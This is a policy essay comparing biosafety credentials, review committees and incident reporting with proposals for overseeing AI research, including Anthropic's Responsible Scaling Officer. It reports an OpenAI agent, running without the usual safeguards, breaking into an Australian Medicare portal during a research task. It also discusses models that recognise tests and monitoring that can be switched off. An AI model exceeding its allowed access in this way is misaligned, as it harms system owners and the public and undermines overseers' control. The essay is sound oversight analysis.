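The International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA) runs a smaller scheme with stricter written rules. Under its *Certificant Code of Conduct Acceptance Form* (2019), people who break the code can lose their certificates. IFBA had issued 112 certificates in biological risk assessment by June 2026 (IFBA, 2026).

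### Two credentials

To become a Registered Biosafety Professional, an applicant sends transcripts, references and an account of their experience to ABSA International, and a board reviews them. Applicants for the Certified Biological Safety Professional credential go through a similar review and then must pass an exam. The association first offered this exam jointly with the American Society for Microbiology in 1997 and took over its development in 2019, according to ABSA International's *Certified Biological Safety Professional (CBSP)*.

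ABSA International considers registration and certification equivalent. Its *Credentialing Evaluation* (2023) explains that neither is a step towards the other, and many people hold both. Registration puts more weight on running a whole biosafety programme, while certification uses the exam to confirm what the person knows.

The current criteria took effect on 1 July 2025. ABSA International's *Professional Credentials in Biosafety* measures experience in "month-equivalents", each equal to one month of full-time biosafety work. Someone who spends 60% of their time on biosafety earns 0.6 of a month-equivalent each month.

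| Highest degree | Experience needed for either credential | Microbiology needed for certification |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 72 month-equivalents (6 years) | 6 semester hours |
| Master's | 54 month-equivalents (4.5 years) | 20 semester hours |
| Doctorate | 36 month-equivalents (3 years) | 30 semester hours |

Both credentials also require at least one three-credit course called "Microbiology" or "Molecular Biology". Registration had no course requirement before.

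Another route to registration takes 120 month-equivalents, or ten years. The association's summary of the 2025 changes offers it to people who studied an unrelated subject, but the application instructions in ABSA International's *Registered Biological Safety Professional (RBP)* describe it as a route for people without a bachelor's degree. An applicant in either position would be wise to ask the board first, although the association's office staff won't say in advance whether someone qualifies.

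The 2025 changes raised the requirement for registration from five years to six for science graduates with a bachelor's degree, but made certification much quicker for some people. Someone with a bachelor's degree and only six semester hours of microbiology previously had to have spent more than half their time on biosafety in 15 of the last 20 years. They now need six years if they work on biosafety full-time.

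The association made the change to reduce confusion and align the two sets of requirements. Those reasons are sensible but have little to do with how long it takes to become competent. A minimum that can fall from 15 years to six in one revision is a convention, and anyone copying these numbers into another field should treat them as conventions.

### One applicant's route

Suppose a biology graduate spends five years handling infectious bacteria in a research laboratory and then, in January 2020, joins a university's biosafety office. She spends 75% of her time on biosafety and the rest on chemical safety. She later moves to a similar job at another university.

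She needs 72 month-equivalents for registration. The board may credit up to 10% of her time in the laboratory, which gives her six months. She has to earn the other 66 in her biosafety jobs, which takes 88 months at 75%, so she can apply in May 2027.

The instructions for certification don't mention any credit for laboratory work, so she needs the full 72 month-equivalents, which takes her until the end of 2027. She then has to apply by 1 February 2028 to sit the exam that June. If she fails, she can try again in each of the next two years. The application and exam fees for both credentials come to $900 if she passes first time.

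This assumes that the board accepts her figure of 75%, which it may reduce if her description of her duties doesn't support it. The board wants evidence that she has helped to manage a programme. Designing a training course counts towards this, but teaching one does not. Sitting on a biosafety committee isn't enough either, unless she is its biosafety officer. Inspection-only jobs can count for no more than half of the experience she needs for registration.

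She also needs three references, including one from her current employer. This is normal for a professional credential but awkward for a safety officer, who may need a letter from the administration a month after telling its vice-president for research that a laboratory should close. The other two references come from earlier biosafety-related positions, which helps, but an officer who has fallen out with an employer is still worse off than one who has never objected to anything.

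The criteria are much harder to meet for the many officers who do biosafety alongside another job. Someone with a bachelor's degree who spends a quarter of their time on biosafety would need 24 years to accumulate 72 month-equivalents. Even that time might not count, because the instructions call for jobs in which biosafety takes up at least 51% of the applicant's time.

### What registration promises and how to keep it

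ABSA International's 2022 *Registered Biosafety Professional (RBP) Application* required applicants to accept that registration was "neither an endorsement nor affirmation by ABSA of my professional competency". Registration meant only that they had presented credentials that met the minimum requirements, though a university hiring a registered professional might assume that ABSA had vouched for the person's ability. A new form replaced the application in December 2025.

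The disclaimer was probably there to protect the association from lawsuits, but it is also accurate. The board reads applicants' documents without visiting their laboratories or watching them investigate a spill.

Both credentials run in five-year cycles. ABSA International's *Credentialing Maintenance (CM) Program Guide* requires holders to collect 40 points per cycle, at least 15 of them from activities such as courses, conferences and publications. Someone who works mostly on biosafety gets two points a year for the job and one for belonging to the association, for a total of 15 over five years. They could earn the other 25 by attending conferences or approved courses for an average of five full days a year.

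The association audits a random 10% of the forms that holders submit. A certified professional who falls short of the required 40 points can retake the exam, which earns all 40 at once. A registered professional who falls short can accept a one-year suspension and make up the missing points, plus eight more.

This system gives officers a reason to stay in touch with colleagues at other institutions, which is useful for people who may be the only biosafety specialist on site. But no points depend on how well an officer's own programme works, so an officer could earn points for attending conferences even if the same safety cabinet failed inspection every year.

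### The argument over making credentials compulsory

ABSA International sent its recommendations to NIH on 16 March 2026, after surveying biosafety professionals in 2025 and 2026. It wanted biosafety committees to have authority and funding comparable to those of the committees that review research on human participants and animals. It also asked NIH to define biosafety officers' responsibilities clearly. NIH seems to agree about the committees, since the draft policy it published that August lists strengthening their role among its aims.

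However, the association "strongly discourages" NIH from requiring officers to have credentials or advanced degrees. It pointed out that people wait a long time to qualify, that small programmes have simpler needs, and that some people can't afford a credential. It thinks institutions should decide for themselves, based on their research and local conditions.

Its argument deserves more weight because it goes against the association's financial interest, since a compulsory credential would bring in many more application fees. But the association also speaks for its members, and most of them would not meet the requirement today. ABSA International's *Professional Credentials in Biosafety* web page lists roughly 630 holders, some of them retired, so about two-thirds or more of the 1,900 experts the association represents have neither credential.

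Some members disagreed in the survey's anonymous comments, which are individual opinions. The respondent who wanted credentialed officers also wanted an outside body to train them, and objected to institutions giving the job to existing staff as a secondary task. Another respondent considered classroom training insufficient and wanted people with practical experience to lead risk assessments in high-risk laboratories. This comment, which received two "likes", supports higher standards but not necessarily an exam.

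In a more popular comment, with 12 likes, a respondent asked for stronger committees and warned against letting an administrator with no laboratory experience approve research unchecked. Likes are a crude measure, and respondents could support this comment without wanting compulsory credentials. But they worried about unqualified people having power over safety, even though their association opposed a formal test of qualifications.

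Texas A&M, whose biosafety officer was untrained, is the best case for the minority view. A compulsory credential would have kept him out of the post, and a better-trained officer would have had less excuse for not knowing the reporting rules. But a credentialed officer would still have worked for a university that had reasons to keep quiet.

The association's objections are much more convincing for small programmes than for dangerous ones. A college that works only with harmless bacteria doesn't need someone with six years' experience, but a level 3 laboratory handling H5N1 influenza probably does. One survey respondent cited a 2022 paper that identified 148 institutions publishing research from level 3 laboratories. If that figure is roughly right, there may already be enough credentialed people to staff them, though some of these people work abroad or for the same employer. A requirement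 limited to level 3 and 4 laboratories, with a few years' notice, would answer most of the association's concerns.

A compromise could also separate training from credentials. In Britain, people can register with ISTR's *Biosafety Accreditation Scheme* as Biosafety Practitioners after completing an accredited course and two years of relevant experience. Only the higher level, Biosafety Professional, requires a portfolio covering five years of work. A US rule modelled on the lower level would have excluded the untrained officer in Texas without making every new officer wait until mid-career.

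### What an exam can test

An exam works well when the examiners know the right answers. By 1997, biosafety staff had four decades of conference papers to draw on. An examiner could ask why soaking a spill is better than spraying it, and anyone who doubted the answer could repeat the experiment with the dropped dishes.

Even in biosafety, some answers were less secure than they seemed. At the 1978 conference, John Harb of the University of North Carolina reported that formaldehyde gas, commonly used to decontaminate rooms and equipment, killed all the bacterial spores only at 75% humidity and with ten hours of contact. At lower humidity, some survived even after 24 hours. In the discussion afterward, people suggested that if his data were correct, everything they had learned about decontamination was wrong.

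If Harb was right, candidates taking an exam in 1977 would have earned marks for knowing the wrong procedure. The checks that examiners now use might not have caught the mistake. After each exam, ABSA International reviews the results with a test analyst and stops scoring questions that perform badly. This can expose a confusing question, but it is much less likely to expose a wrong answer that all the best-prepared candidates have learned from the same textbook.

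Much of AI safety is more like formaldehyde in 1978 than the dropped dishes. An AI safety practitioner can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous request in a given test. It is much harder to know whether a good result means the model will behave well after release, especially if the model can recognize a test. Examiners could avoid that question, but then passing would be little evidence of competence in the most important part of the job. Or they could choose an answer, which might be out of date long before a five-year cycle ended.

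Some of the knowledge that AI safety staff need is settled enough to test with an exam, including the statistics of a well-designed test, ordinary computer security, and the law on what a company must report and when. Existing certificates in AI governance mostly cover this kind of material. For example, the International Association of Privacy Professionals launched one in 2024 with an exam on AI laws and standards and on how organizations should govern the systems they build or use. Passing it is good evidence that someone can tell an employer which rules apply, but weak evidence that they can judge whether a new model is safe to release.

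A portfolio like the one in the British scheme might suit the unsettled part of AI safety better. Assessors could read an applicant's evaluations and ask what would have changed the conclusion, or why the applicant trusted one test over another. They would need to agree on what careful work looks like, but not on whether the model was safe. This would be difficult in practice because AI companies keep many evaluations confidential and the most knowledgeable assessors may work for competitors. Requiring long experience would also be a bigger obstacle than in biosafety, because few people have worked in AI safety for six years and the methods they used at the start may no longer be relevant.

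Even if a certificate were compulsory, a company could still appoint the most agreeable person who had one. The certificate might also make a weak appointment look respectable.

A professional body could do more for its members' independence by enforcing a code of conduct. If officers would lose their certificate for signing a report they knew to be false, they would have a personal reason to refuse that their employer could not remove. This rule doesn't require settled science, because people can usually tell whether they believe what they are signing. But the threat works only if losing the certificate harms the officer, and an officer who loses a credential that no employer requires can keep the same job. The association didn't mention this drawback of voluntary credentials in its letter to NIH.

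## Proposals to copy biosafety oversight into AI research

AI safety could borrow credentials from biosafety, but some researchers have proposed the larger step of borrowing its main structure: a committee that reviews risky experiments before they start, a licence for the most dangerous work, and an official responsible for it. One detailed design dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and parts of it are now outdated.

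### Jordan's committee

Jordan, a public administration scholar at Virginia Tech, complained in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) that people kept calling for AI review boards without working out how to build one. Jordan compared the three kinds of committee that already review research at US institutions: those for human participants, animals and biosafety.

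She took the idea of a public register of projects from the committees for human research. Animal research committees include veterinarians, so she wanted hers to include AI experts with real power and, eventually, a member to speak "for" the AI. But she judged biosafety committees the best analogue, because they are the newest of the three and review the research with the most uncertain science. They also had graded categories of risk and a way to pass difficult cases to a national body.

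Jordan adapted the four biological risk groups as follows.

| Group | Possible effect on people or animals | Jordan's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to their welfare or ability to make decisions | Games that adjust to the player |
| 2 | Limited harm if nobody takes precautions in time | Autocorrect; diagnostic software that erodes doctors' own skills |
| 3 | Significant harm, so developers should build countermeasures alongside the system | Machines that form emotional bonds, as in the film *A.I.* |
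| 4 | Irreparable harm, with countermeasures a distant prospect | Self-replicating superintelligence beyond human control |

Broadly, researchers would only have to notify the local committee about group 1 projects, but would need its approval for group 2 projects. Projects in groups 3 and 4 would also go to a national committee, as would any system that its developers wanted to deploy without a reliable way to shut it down. Teaching demonstrations on systems with no network connection would be exempt.

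The local committee would have at least seven human members, including at least one from outside the institution. A designated institutional official would accept responsibility for the committee, and the institution would file a written assurance with a government agency. Jordan left open which agency. Congress would have to authorize the national committee.

Jordan worried that the national committee in her plan might get more projects than it could handle. She was also unsure when an official could be fined or jailed for approving a harmful project or failing to send it to the committee. She asked who "wears the orange jumpsuit" if AI research goes wrong. She credited the phrase to an administrator at Texas A&M in 2002, four years before the university's unreported *Brucella* infection.

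Another problem is that her proposed national committee copies a part of biosafety oversight that NIH had just scaled back. She modelled it on a 15-person NIH committee that held public hearings on difficult genetic engineering projects. By her own account, NIH reorganized that committee in April 2019, six months before she published, and gave it a broader role in discussing science, safety and ethics.

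### Lessons from the select agent programme

In 2023 Anderson-Samways and Acharya, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed the select agent programme as a model instead. They liked that its licences cover research and development, whereas most licensing rules apply to products that companies sell. A dangerous pathogen is a risk even in storage, and an AI model can likewise be stolen, or perhaps cause harm, before its release. They wanted to license only the riskiest AI development, to avoid burdening everyone else.

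Anderson-Samways and Acharya had some evidence that the programme stops experiments. Between 2014 and 2021 it received 113 requests for experiments that might need special permission. Only 20 of them did, and the programme refused eight, which might well have gone ahead without it. Much of the pair's other evidence came from interviews with three former CDC officials. All three considered registration effective, but they had worked on the programme and might be expected to favour it.

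Hadshar spent about 40 hours reviewing biosafety standards in 2023 and found that the field has very little data on outcomes, such as the number of accidents per year of laboratory work. Proposals to copy these standards into AI therefore rely on rules that look sensible but whose effect on safety nobody has measured well.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya's main criticism was that the programme regulates a list of pathogens experts already know to be dangerous, and does little to address the possibility that someone will engineer a new one. They preferred Canada's system, which covers a much wider range of pathogens and requires research laboratories to submit a plan for managing risks, including the risk that others will misuse the results. Canada also keeps a list of especially sensitive agents, but work with these agents makes up 0.2% of the work it regulates.

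For AI, they recommended checklists for known hazards and case-by-case assessment for the rest. If nobody could reliably assess a model's risks, they thought development might have to slow or pause until somebody could. This goes well beyond ordinary biosafety practice, though the scientists who called for a moratorium in 1974 asked for something similar.

Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing such proposals, have also looked at the federal handbook that describes the four biosafety levels. The handbook advises laboratories to reassess the risks before each new procedure, consult an outside expert and choose stricter precautions when data are lacking. An AI company could adopt these practices without waiting for a law, but it could also drop them at any time because the handbook is only advisory.

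### What governments have taken up

No government appears to have adopted Jordan's committee or an AI version of the select agent programme. A newer proposal, GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, borrows directly from biosafety but is narrower, covering AI used in biology. It recommends that people should need biosafety certification or similar assurances to use models with high-risk biological abilities. It also recommends a central register of accidents and near-misses, building on select agent reporting.

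Governments have shown more interest in incident reporting, especially since an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own using software tools) broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. The agent belonged to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In November, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. On reporting, the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this recommendation creates no duty and has no start date. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) made mandatory reporting sound more settled than it was.

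The Australian government made a firmer promise when it released the recommendations. It plans a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Britain is further from adopting this kind of oversight. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has a chapter on gaps in regulation. The chapter's headings include enforceable containment, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would be familiar to a biosafety officer.

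Copying the whole biosafety system would require AI research to resemble laboratory biology in five ways. People would have to be able to classify hazards in advance, inspect containment, and review work before it starts. An outside body would have to be able to make companies comply, and reviewers inside a company would have to be independent enough for their reviews to be useful.

### Sorting hazards beforehand

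Experts assign a familiar microbe to a risk group largely because of what it has done to people. A new AI model has no such history, so its developers have to learn what it can do by testing it, and they may miss things. Jordan's examples show how hard it is to predict what AI systems will be able to do, since none of them resembles a general-purpose agent that can research health spending and then break into a website to get the figures. She might have put that agent in group 2 with the diagnostic software if she had judged it by its purpose.

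Biologists have the same difficulty with organisms that don't exist yet. Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe a 2010 report by a US National Research Council committee. The committee concluded that scientists were decades away from being able to predict how dangerous a pathogen is from its genome with the certainty that regulation requires. It suggested instead putting a "yellow flag" on known genetic sequences that could contribute to a threat. The AI equivalent would be to flag a model that is unusually large, was trained in an unusual way, or behaves as earlier models did before they turned out to be dangerous.

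Flags like these are good enough for deciding which models need a closer look, but they don't justify trusting a model that has none. Jordan's rules for escalation contain a better idea than her risk groups do, because they depend partly on where developers plan to run a system, which can be checked without predicting the system's abilities. For example, she would have the national committee advise on a self-correcting system planned for a loosely controlled, networked environment.

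### Inspecting containment

A biosafety inspector can read the pressure gauge on a safety cabinet. AI containment, by contrast, consists largely of settings that an engineer can change right after an inspection, such as which networks a model can reach, which passwords it has and who can switch off its monitoring.

Laboratories, too, can behave better when they expect an inspection. A study of about 2,250 violations of the select agent rules, which Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite, found that unannounced inspections uncovered more high-risk violations than scheduled ones. For AI, they recommended keeping the tests secret and changing them often, because a developer who had seen a test could train a model to pass it. They were less sure that surprise visits would help, since a model trained to pass would do so whether or not the visit was announced.

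AI systems are easier to inspect than laboratories in one respect, because computers can record everything an agent does. Investigators at Texas A&M had to work out how bacteria had probably reached a researcher's eyes, whereas OpenAI could search its records in August to find out what an agent had done early one morning in June. Because companies can alter records, one suggestion from the forum discussions is that laboratories should publish cryptographic timestamps, short codes that would later reveal whether anyone had changed a file. Such timestamps could have helped to settle when Texas A&M's biosafety officer wrote his accident report.

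A shortage of people who can interpret the records may be a bigger obstacle. One expert told Hadshar that US biosafety inspections rely on checklists because the inspectors aren't sophisticated enough to take a more consultative approach. A former official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that some select agent inspectors came straight from university and got five days of training. AI companies also pay far more than governments.

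Still, governments can hire such people. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a British minister's statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) says the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. Australia's professional body for technology workers has asked where the Australian government will find similar specialists.

### Reviewing work before it starts

A biosafety committee reviews a written description of an experiment, but AI developers' work often isn't divided into experiments large enough to review individually. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI went through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" when it looked back for incidents. No committee could review that many runs one at a time, and a committee that tried would soon approve them without reading the descriptions.

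Biosafety committees approve a protocol rather than each step of the work, and the researcher comes back if the plan changes. An AI committee could do the same for a whole class of runs by deciding what the agents may connect to, which safeguards must stay on and who monitors the agents. Removing a safeguard would then need approval, just as moving the dengue virus from cell cultures into mice does.

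The number of cases to review becomes manageable if the list of restricted work is short. The select agent programme received the 113 requests over eight years, and those that needed permission came from only nine of 276 registered institutions. An AI regulator could similarly reserve outside review for a few kinds of work, such as training a model much larger than any before it.

Delay is harder to solve. One former official interviewed by Anderson-Samways and Acharya had a colleague who faced a year's wait for select agent registration. An AI model would be obsolete after a year's wait, so companies would have a strong reason to describe their projects in ways that avoid review. An AI committee would have to decide within days. That is possible, since one company that runs biosafety committees for hire aims for six business days, but such speed also makes critics suspect rubber-stamping.

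### Making companies comply

The leading AI companies build the most powerful models but don't depend on research grants, so a funding condition like NIH's would mostly bind academics. Jordan's committees would be voluntary at those companies, where they matter most, unless a law required them.

Voluntary rules may work better than this suggests. Hadshar reports that Paul Berg, who chaired the panel behind the 1974 moratorium, believed companies followed the NIH Guidelines more closely than the universities that had to follow them. Companies probably had more money for safety and were more afraid of being sued. But the comparison is only Berg's impression, and biotechnology firms were not usually racing each other to do the experiments that the Guidelines restricted.

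A law modelled on the select agent rules would bind the companies too. Narayan told Parliament that Britain cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. The lack of an outside means of compelling AI companies in 2026 is therefore political and could change, as it did in biology, where the US had no select agent programme before 1996. Anderson-Samways and Acharya noted that the current version of that programme followed terrorist attacks, and suggested that strict AI rules might also have to wait for a "warning shot". Australia's plan for a regulator, which came five months after the break-in, fits that pattern.

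GovAI's proposal would use a different form of leverage, access to the model. An AI company can refuse to serve a biologist who lacks certification, as a supplier can refuse to ship a pathogen. This gives AI companies power over laboratories but does not put the companies themselves under anyone's control.

### Independence of the reviewers

Jordan's committee would be less independent than the biosafety committees she admired. NIH requires at least two outsiders on a committee of five, whereas she asked for at least one on a committee of seven. A single outsider among six employees would need unusual confidence to object, particularly if the employees understand the system better. An AI company would also want the outsider to sign a confidentiality agreement, and many qualified people work for its competitors or hope to work for the company.

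Jordan knew that institutions might stack committees or that powerful interests might capture them, so she added checks above the committee, including the national body, the public register and the official who could be held liable. Experience in biosafety supports the national body and the register more than the liable official. Texas A&M had a responsible official and still reported its *Brucella* infection a year late. Hadshar's interviews also suggest that biosafety staff often have weak links to senior management, so a company could satisfy a rule like Jordan's by giving the title to somebody its executives rarely listen to.

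Insiders can also ignore good evidence of their own. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recount that Dugway, a US Army facility, shipped anthrax samples despite tests there showing that they were still above the permitted concentration. They thought this might explain why a government review later suggested independent testing, since an outside result would have been harder to ignore.

Like local biosafety committees, internal reviewers are still worth having because an outside inspector who comes twice a year won't know when a team switches off its monitoring between visits.

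### The Medicare breach and a 24-hour rule

The break-in that prompted Australia's plans is a useful test of what a reporting rule could achieve. Information Age reconstructed the timeline from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent got into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible, that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

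NIH's draft policy would require certain laboratory incidents to be reported within 24 hours. If Australia had applied the same deadline to AI companies, they would have had to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | With a 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | No change |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | The clock starts |
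| 13 August | No notice to Australia | OpenAI must have notified the government |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | The government has known for four weeks |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | Depends on where the earlier notice went |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the weakness in the portal | Probably happens in August |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute have heard | Probably happens in August |

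The rule would have brought the notice forward by at least 28 days. That would have mattered because the portal was still vulnerable, and an attacker could have found the weakness. It would also have given Prime Minister Anthony Albanese less reason to complain that disclosure took nearly three months, a complaint reported in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). But even with perfect compliance, Australia would have waited 55 days, because OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find out what its agent had done.

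The deadline wouldn't have prevented the delays in Canberra either. OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours before a daily check. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the company conceded it had handled its response badly. Yet an email to that inbox could have satisfied a rule that only required "notice" to the agency. The select agent programme avoids this by telling institutions whom to contact. An AI rule would need a contact point with someone on duty who confirms receipt and knows which other agencies to call.

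A rule's wording would also matter. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability". Based on OpenAI's findings, a rule limited to leaks of personal data might not have applied. Australia's recommendation mentions "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", which would cover this case, though a company could dispute whether a less dramatic episode was misaligned. University staff in Wisconsin could have made a similar argument about what counted as a "potential" exposure.

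A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also rewards companies for not looking. OpenAI found the breach because it reviewed its old records, and a company that never did so would have had nothing to report. In Philadelphia the NRC penalized late reports of errors that the hospital should have recognized, but applying that standard to billions of runs would be harsh. A fairer rule would require companies to check the records of agents with internet access within a fixed time. If OpenAI had checked within a week and caught the breach, it would have had to report it by 27 June under a 24-hour deadline, 75 days before it actually did.

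Companies may still hesitate to report if doing so could lead to prosecution. The Australian review also suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, which would give developers a reason to take care but also a reason not to report harm that had occurred. Australia could limit the use of mandatory reports in prosecutions, as Canada does, and still prosecute using other evidence.

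All of this concerns what happens after a breach. Albanese called the direct effects of this breach minor, but a faster report would do little about the harm from a serious one. A review beforehand might have prevented the breach, but only if the reviewers had asked why an agent without the usual safeguards needed to reach outside websites. The task alone would not have worried them, since research on medical spending sounds harmless. Jordan's proposed application form includes a section on network access and cybersecurity.

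## Safety officers appointed by AI companies

Jordan's design included an official who would be accountable for the risky AI projects an institution approved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created a post of this kind before any law required one. Its Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from AI. In the policy's first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint this officer.

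Both known holders of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer post are co-founders of the company. According to the website AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer.

### What the officer does

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and lists six duties for the company's safety officer. If Anthropic wants to sell a new model through a large cloud company, for example, the officer has to approve the release based on an assessment of the model's risks. The officer also reviews major contracts, so if a clause promised the cloud company a version without the usual safeguards, the officer should learn of it before anyone signs. A similar review could have helped the Philadelphia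 hospital, whose contract left the outside doctors and physicists beyond the safety officer's authority.

Anthropic's safety officer oversees how the company carries out its safety policy, including whether the work gets enough resources. US hospitals must give their radiation safety officers sufficient resources, but those officers don't oversee the budget. On paper, Anthropic's officer has more influence over money than most safety officers in older fields.

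The officer also receives reports of policy violations, interprets unclear wording in the policy, and proposes changes to it. Radiation safety officers interpret rules too, but the NRC can overrule them, and they can't rewrite the federal regulations.

### Approving a risk report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. The company's experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who together decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead.

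The policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the head of the company disagree. It seems to require both to approve, which would give the officer a veto. But the officer would be using it against the head of the company, with no written procedure for taking the dispute to anyone else.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after the decision. The trust is a group of advisers who are neither employees nor investors, and it can elect a majority of the seven-member board. It also advises the board and management, according to Anthropic's announcement of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a new trustee. Outside members of a university biosafety committee have no comparable power over the people who run the university.

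Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026 and has since stepped down to work for the company, according to Anthropic. A trustee who may want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. The trust would be more independent if its members had to wait a year or two before joining the staff.

The board and the trust must approve a report themselves if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", meaning the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are about as dangerous. This extra check is sensible because every company in a race can make the same argument, and it could justify releasing almost anything.

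Outside reviewers provide another check, but the policy requires a full review only when a report covers models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research and its public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time, and since April 2026 the choice of reviewers has required its approval.

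The conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers are strict. A reviewing organization may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. But the chief executive and the officer have made their decision by the time reviewers comment. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, which would help those two bodies but still leave the original decision to insiders.

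Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers topics from monitoring AI agents inside the company to reviewing models before staff use them. It includes Claude's review of one of the risk assessments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that he had doubted the value of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He adds that this assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst.

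### Complaints about the officer

An Anthropic engineer who thinks a team has skipped a required test can report it anonymously or by name. The engineer can send the complaint to the officer or to other recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Texas A&M had no arrangement like this in 2006, when the official who should have reported the *Brucella* infection was also responsible for preventing the violations behind it. The select agent programme now requires institutions to give staff government hotline numbers. Anthropic's reporting channels, by contrast, all lead to people inside the company or on its board.

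Anthropic promises to investigate every report and update the board on these reports every quarter. If it confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public. It also promises to protect people from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Because these are the employer's own promises, how much they help a dismissed employee depends on employment and whistleblower law.

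AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that Anthropic's reporting policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to separate policies, which the company had not published at the time. An employee would first have to work out which kind of wrongdoing they had seen. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). This could help people like the physicists in Philadelphia, who didn't know what counted as a reportable error.

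About once a year, an outside organization checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the officer signed a risk report on time, but it doesn't judge whether signing it, or any other decision, was right. The evidence on biosafety committees has the same limitation, since most of it concerns meetings and minutes.

Anthropic also reviews itself, and in 2024 it admitted several lapses from the first year. It completed one set of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have underestimated what the model could do. In another area, the tests weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

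The company then changed its policy to extend the interval between tests from three months to six, and it acknowledged in the new version that nobody could yet measure the safety margin with confidence. Both changes have reasonable explanations, because rushed tests can be worse than late ones and a requirement that nobody can meet is of little use. But a hospital that missed a reporting deadline by three days couldn't give itself twice as long to report.

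### A threshold that keeps moving

The policy's threshold for automated AI research shows why it matters who writes the rule. Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

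Doubling the speed of progress means making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year as the year before and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so achieving that gain in one year would count as doubling.

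Anthropic revised this threshold twice between April and July 2026. In April it clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much or more, leaving overall progress steady or slowing. It reasoned that this trend might continue without ever leading to runaway growth.

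The July change took effect on the 8th. The August risk report assessed models as they stood on the 15th.

The report concluded that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report using a private version and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, which in the policy's example would be a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

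When a measurement comes this close to the limit, a small change in the definition can decide the result. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer decide whether the company has crossed a threshold, and they can also propose moving it, with the board approving changes after consulting the trust. The timing of the July revision may well be a coincidence, and Anthropic's explanation, that the start of runaway self-improvement is hard to define, is believable.

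The Department of Veterans Affairs tried something similar after the errors in Philadelphia. It proposed new criteria under which most of the errors would no longer have counted, but the NRC refused. Under a policy like Anthropic's, the department's own managers could have proposed the new criteria and its own board could have adopted them.

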